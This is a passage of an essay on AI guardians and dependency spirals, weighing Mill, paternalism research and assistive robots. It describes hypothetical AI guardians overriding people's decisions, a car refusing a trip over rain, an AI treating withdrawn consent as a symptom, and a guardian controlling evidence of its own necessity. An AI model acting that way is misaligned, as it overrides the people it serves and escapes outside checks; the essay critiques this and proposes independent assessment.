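People already let AI act for them, though mostly by choice. Human guardians often take over because waiting takes too long, and an AI would have less need to. A program that talks a woman through dressing could wait 25 minutes while she does her buttons without making anyone else wait. This is a reason to expect an AI guardian to do less damage than a busy care home. However, the company that runs it might have other reasons to make it take over. If customers can sue after a fall but not after a slow loss of skill, the company will probably put preventing falls first, and if it charges by use, it earns more when people use the program more.

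The experiments with chatbots provide fairly good evidence that people practise less when AI does their work. The evidence that they become less competent is weaker, particularly for skills they already had.

There is hardly any direct evidence of an AI treating people's decline as a reason to control them. People in courts and care homes have done this, and software could do it without any motive. Suppose a company trains an AI to judge competence using the records of people already in care. Residents who don't cook are recorded as needing meals provided, whether or not they could cook. The AI then recommends providing meals to similar people, who also stop cooking, and their records are used in the next round of training.

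Predictive policing software has a similar problem. In 2018, Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically that a program that sends police to places with more recorded crime can keep sending them to the same district. Police find more crime where they patrol, and the new records seem to confirm the program's choice. The researchers also found that the program could avoid this loop if it corrected for where police had been looking. An AI guardian could make the same mistake about people's competence, and it could make a comparable correction only if it sometimes let them try things on their own.

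### A gap that widens without any decline

An AI that takes over whenever it is much better than a person can reach that point by improving, even if the person gets no worse. For example, if both are scored out of 100 for managing money and the AI takes over when it is at least 20 points ahead, it can gain that lead by raising its own score while the person's stays the same.

| Situation | AI's score | Person's unaided score | Gap |
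|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Only the AI improves | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Only the person declines | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Both change | 85 | 55 | 30 |

The AI takes over in all three of the later situations. But if only the AI improves, the person still manages her money as well as before, so this is not a dependency spiral. One could still begin later, once she has stopped practising. Nobody can tell which situation she is in from the gap between her ability and the AI's alone, so somebody has to test her without help against a fixed standard.

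In the near future, improvement in AI will probably account for most of any widening of the gap between AI and human competence. Krook cites a 2025 estimate by the research organisation METR that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. These figures mostly concern software tasks, which are very different from deciding where to live. Still, healthy adults rarely lose an established skill that fast.

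It therefore matters whether the guardian judges people against a fixed standard or against itself. American courts generally ask whether someone is unable to manage her affairs, not whether somebody else would manage them better. If they asked the second question, almost anyone could lose control of her savings to a good financial adviser. As the AI improved, a comparative standard would eventually make everyone a ward, with no way to regain control through practice, but a fixed standard would give no new reason to take over from people who were managing.

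Kulveit and colleagues make a parallel distinction about influence. In "relative disempowerment" people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, while in "absolute disempowerment" they struggle to meet even basic needs. Either could happen to people who have lost no skill. The AI case differs from the nursing home because an AI's abilities can double within months, while the staff's skill at dressing residents stays about the same.

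### Mill on practice, subjection and despotism

John Stuart Mill made the best-known argument that abilities need exercise. In *On Liberty* (1859) he wrote that our mental and moral powers, like our muscles, are "improved only by being used", and that someone who just follows custom gets no practice at choosing. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he applied this to a perfectly good despot, a figure very close to Krook's well-meaning AI. One man of "superhuman mental activity" would manage everything for a passive people, whose minds would weaken because nothing depended on what they thought.

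Mill's comparison with muscles is only partly right. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on chess, music and memory training and found that practising one mental skill does little for unrelated ones. Choosing one's own dinner may therefore do little to preserve the ability to choose a surgeon. An AI guardian that left people many small decisions but made the important ones itself could weaken their ability to make important decisions, while appearing to give them plenty of practice.

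In *The Subjection of Women* (1869) Mill was more concerned with hidden ability. He called what people took to be women's nature "an eminently artificial thing", because women had grown up with some of their abilities repressed and others artificially encouraged. He argued that nobody could know what women were capable of while they lived under men's authority. He added that there is no need to forbid people to do what they can't do anyway. This point would be hard for an AI guardian to answer where failure is harmless, since nothing is gained by stopping a man who can't write a poem from trying. The point is much weaker where failure is dangerous, as in driving.

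Mill excluded children and what he called "backward" societies from his principle of liberty, an exception that amounts to a theory of guardianship. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aimed to improve them and actually did so. This was a practical question for Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years. But his argument that nobody can know what women could do while men rule them counts against him here, because it also applies to Indians under British rule.

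The conditions Mill attached to his exception are more useful than the exception itself. He wrote that "leading-strings" were acceptable only as a way of gradually training people to walk alone. A guardian held to these conditions would have to show that its wards were becoming more able, and would lose its authority if they weren't. Most guardians in courts and care homes would fail this test, or at least have never been required to pass it.

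### The modern objection to paternalism

The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Gregory Mitchell restated the argument in economic terms in *Government Regulation of Irrationality* (2006). They were responding to proposals that governments should protect people from predictable errors of judgement. They objected that these proposals treat the errors as fixed, even though people learn from their mistakes. Learning takes effort, and a policy that removes the consequences of bad decisions also removes some of the reason to make that effort, so it may prolong the errors it was meant to correct.

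The philosopher Luc Bovens raised a related concern about nudges in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009). A nudge steers people without forbidding anything, for example by putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria. Bovens worried that people constantly nudged towards good choices over many years might take less responsibility for their own welfare, and go back to their old habits whenever the nudges stopped.

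Neither work shows how large the effect is, and it surely varies a lot. Most people choose a pension only a few times and don't find out for decades whether they chose well, so automatic enrolment deprives them of little useful practice. Somebody who shops every week gets quick feedback and many chances to improve. The objection is therefore strongest for frequent decisions where mistakes do little harm, which are also the decisions where protection helps least. An AI guardian would be more worrying than a single nudge because it could cover nearly all of these decisions at once.

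### Relying on incompetence one has caused

It seems wrong for a guardian to justify its authority by pointing to its ward's incompetence if the guardian caused that incompetence. The law has a similar principle, that people should not profit from their own wrongdoing. In 1889 a New York court applied it when it refused to let a young man inherit under the will of the grandfather he had poisoned.

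The objection makes one claim about evidence and one about morality. The claim about evidence is hard to dispute, since incompetence that custody caused can't show that custody was justified when it began. The moral claim is that the guardian may not use this incompetence as a reason to continue custody either. That is much more doubtful, because a guardian who helped a sick man for six months and unintentionally weakened him has done nothing like poisoning a relative.

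The man also needs help now, whoever caused the need. If a surgeon damages a patient's leg, the patient still needs crutches, and the surgeon has a greater duty than a stranger to provide them. Stopping help at once would make the ward suffer for the guardian's mistake. The discharge of psychiatric patients to places without housing or support shows what can follow. An AI guardian that suddenly shut down might do similar harm to people who had not paid a bill or planned a meal for twenty years.

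Some skills may also be worth losing. Krook discusses self-driving cars and cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Some of the researchers worked for Waymo, but even a much smaller benefit would save many lives if it held everywhere. It seems acceptable for people to forget how to drive in exchange for that benefit, provided that they can still get around when the cars stop working.

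Krook replies by imagining a car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because of heavy rain. An owner who has given up the skill of driving can still decide where to go, so losing the skill doesn't justify taking that decision from him.

A further reply is that everyone depends on other people. Few of us could grow our own food or set a broken bone, and nobody calls farmers and doctors our guardians. This is a good answer to the claim that dependence is bad in itself, but the danger in guardianship comes from combining help with the power to judge whether the person may refuse it. A man can dismiss his accountant, by contrast, because the accountant doesn't get to decide whether he is competent to do so.

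*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise an AI to help them live up to their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. A man might reasonably use his freedom to authorise an AI to block his gambling, knowing that he would be angry about it on Friday night. But if he changes his mind after a year, and the AI treats this as a symptom of his addiction, he is in much the same position as Goffman's patients. Consent also does not prevent a loss of skill, since people can agree to help that weakens them.

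### A duty to restore competence

These replies show that causing a need is not a reason to stop meeting it, but they don't show that the guardian may carry on as before. Somebody who damages another person's property normally has to repair it, and a guardian who has damaged a ward's competence seems to owe her something similar. This would mean continuing to give her the help she needs now, leaving more to her as she improves, and giving up control over each matter once she can manage it.

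The duty can't require the impossible, so it doesn't apply where dementia has permanently destroyed an ability. It also depends on what the ward wants. Many of Kelman's patients turned down rehabilitation even after much persuasion, and forcing someone to relearn cooking for the sake of her autonomy would be absurd. But she should be able to decline the lessons without losing the right to decide what she eats.

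Usually nobody can prove who caused the loss, so if the duty applied only after such proof, it would almost never apply. A better rule would make the guardian responsible for trying to restore any skill that it had given her little chance to practise. The guardian would sometimes waste effort on losses that illness had caused, but a time limit would keep the waste small. If three months of patient practice achieved nothing, the guardian could reasonably stop and try again later.

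The duty applies only to competence that somebody has lost or never had the chance to gain. It does not help a person whose AI guardian took over because the AI improved, since she has not lost any competence. Her complaint is that the guardian used the wrong standard, and the remedy is to let her make her own decisions again.

### Help that shrinks

An AI guardian could try to avoid the spiral by teaching people and withdrawing as they improved. Engineers have already built simple machines that do this for movement. After a stroke, a patient may practise walking or reaching with a robot that supplies some of the force. An "assist-as-needed" robot tries to supply as little as possible. A typical rule for setting the help is:

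next help = f × present help + g × present error

The designers choose the constants f and g. If f is 1, the robot keeps supplying the same force after the errors have gone. If f is 0.9, the help falls by 10 per cent after each movement without errors, and by about half after seven such movements. When the help becomes too small, errors return and the robot adds some back. A patient who permanently needs help will keep making small errors, because the robot tests whether he still needs it by reducing it.

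Eric Wolbrecht and colleagues tested a robot of this kind with stroke patients in 2008. When patients could let the robot do the work, they reduced their own effort, which researchers call "slacking". Reducing the robot's force whenever errors were small made the patients contribute more. Slacking resembles the first half of a dependency spiral, but here it happened within a training session, so it was a drop in effort rather than a loss of ability.

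George Hornby and colleagues reported a randomised trial the same year, with 48 people who could walk but had long-standing disabilities from a stroke. A robot guided some participants' legs through a regular walking pattern, while a therapist helped the others by hand, only as needed. After 12 half-hour sessions, the therapist's group had gained more walking speed. The amount of help is a plausible explanation, but a therapist also encourages people and notices things, which a robot of that period couldn't do.

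Mihailidis's group applied a similar idea to an everyday task. Their COACH system watches a person with dementia wash his hands and prompts him if he gets stuck, much like the assistants Hanniffy and Kelly trained. In a 2008 study of six people, those with moderate dementia completed 11 per cent more of the steps without a caregiver when the system was on, and needed 60 per cent fewer interactions with one. The result is encouraging, but the study was tiny, and it measured independence from the caregiver while participants still had the machine to help them.

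These systems work on tasks with quick and obvious errors. A robot can measure many times a second how far a foot is from where it should be. There is no such measurement for a woman's decision about moving in with her son, and the result may not be clear for years. An AI guardian could therefore use this approach much more safely for shopping, cooking or a small budget than for housing or surgery. In Turkish classrooms, GPT Tutor did less harm than ordinary chat, which suggests that the approach can also work for schoolwork.

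Other researchers have tried to train AI to increase people's options without knowing their goals. Mitelut and colleagues describe work by Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021), who trained a software agent to help another agent by maximising the number of states that the other could reach in future. If a door blocks the other agent's way, for example, the helper has a reason to open it, whatever the other agent wants on the far side. An AI guardian with this aim would have a reason to avoid restricting people, a clear advantage over one that only tries to keep them safe.

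The number of states a person can reach is a poor measure of competence. A chauffeur lets a man reach more places this afternoon than a driving lesson does, so an AI rewarded for the number of places he can reach would probably drive him rather than teach him. Its designers could instead count only the places he could reach without the AI's help. That would reward teaching, but it would also require the AI to predict what he could do alone, and it can't learn to do that well unless it sometimes leaves him alone.

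### Checking the guardian's assessment

An AI guardian that reduced its help as people improved would still be judging its own success. Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems will increasingly have to assess effects on human agency, because people won't be able to foresee the consequences of a far more intelligent system's actions. That may be true of some consequences, but a guardian that made these assessments would control the evidence about whether anyone still needed it. Wards already struggle to prove they have regained capacity when a human guardian has made all their decisions.

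Occasional tests would not be enough to measure a person's competence accurately. Suppose an AI orders a man's groceries twice a week and leaves one order in ten to him, which gives about ten tests a year. If he gets 70 per cent of orders right on average, he has about one chance in seven of getting at least nine of those ten right. The AI could easily overestimate him or underestimate someone more capable. A guardian would have to give up a fair amount of control to get an accurate measurement, and a cautious one is unlikely to do that.

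Another AI could check the results, ideally one from a different company with nothing to gain from keeping people dependent. But if both systems learned from records of people in custody, they could share the same mistake. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar difficulty in government, where people may need more AI to review AI decisions.

In Krook's scenario, an AI becomes guardian of everyone. Unlike nursing home residents, its wards could not be compared with similar people outside its care, and no withdrawal test could show what they had lost. All the human assessors would be wards too. A comparison would be possible only if some people kept living without the guardian. They would have to be ordinary volunteers chosen by lottery, because the people most eager to refuse it would probably be unusually capable.

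For individual wards, the checks could be much simpler. An assessor less intelligent than the AI can still see whether a woman can pay her bills for three months. He needs access to her accounts, the authority to switch the guardian off for that long, and a standard that the guardian didn't set. The rule could then be that the guardian loses control of her money at the end of the trial unless it can show that she failed.
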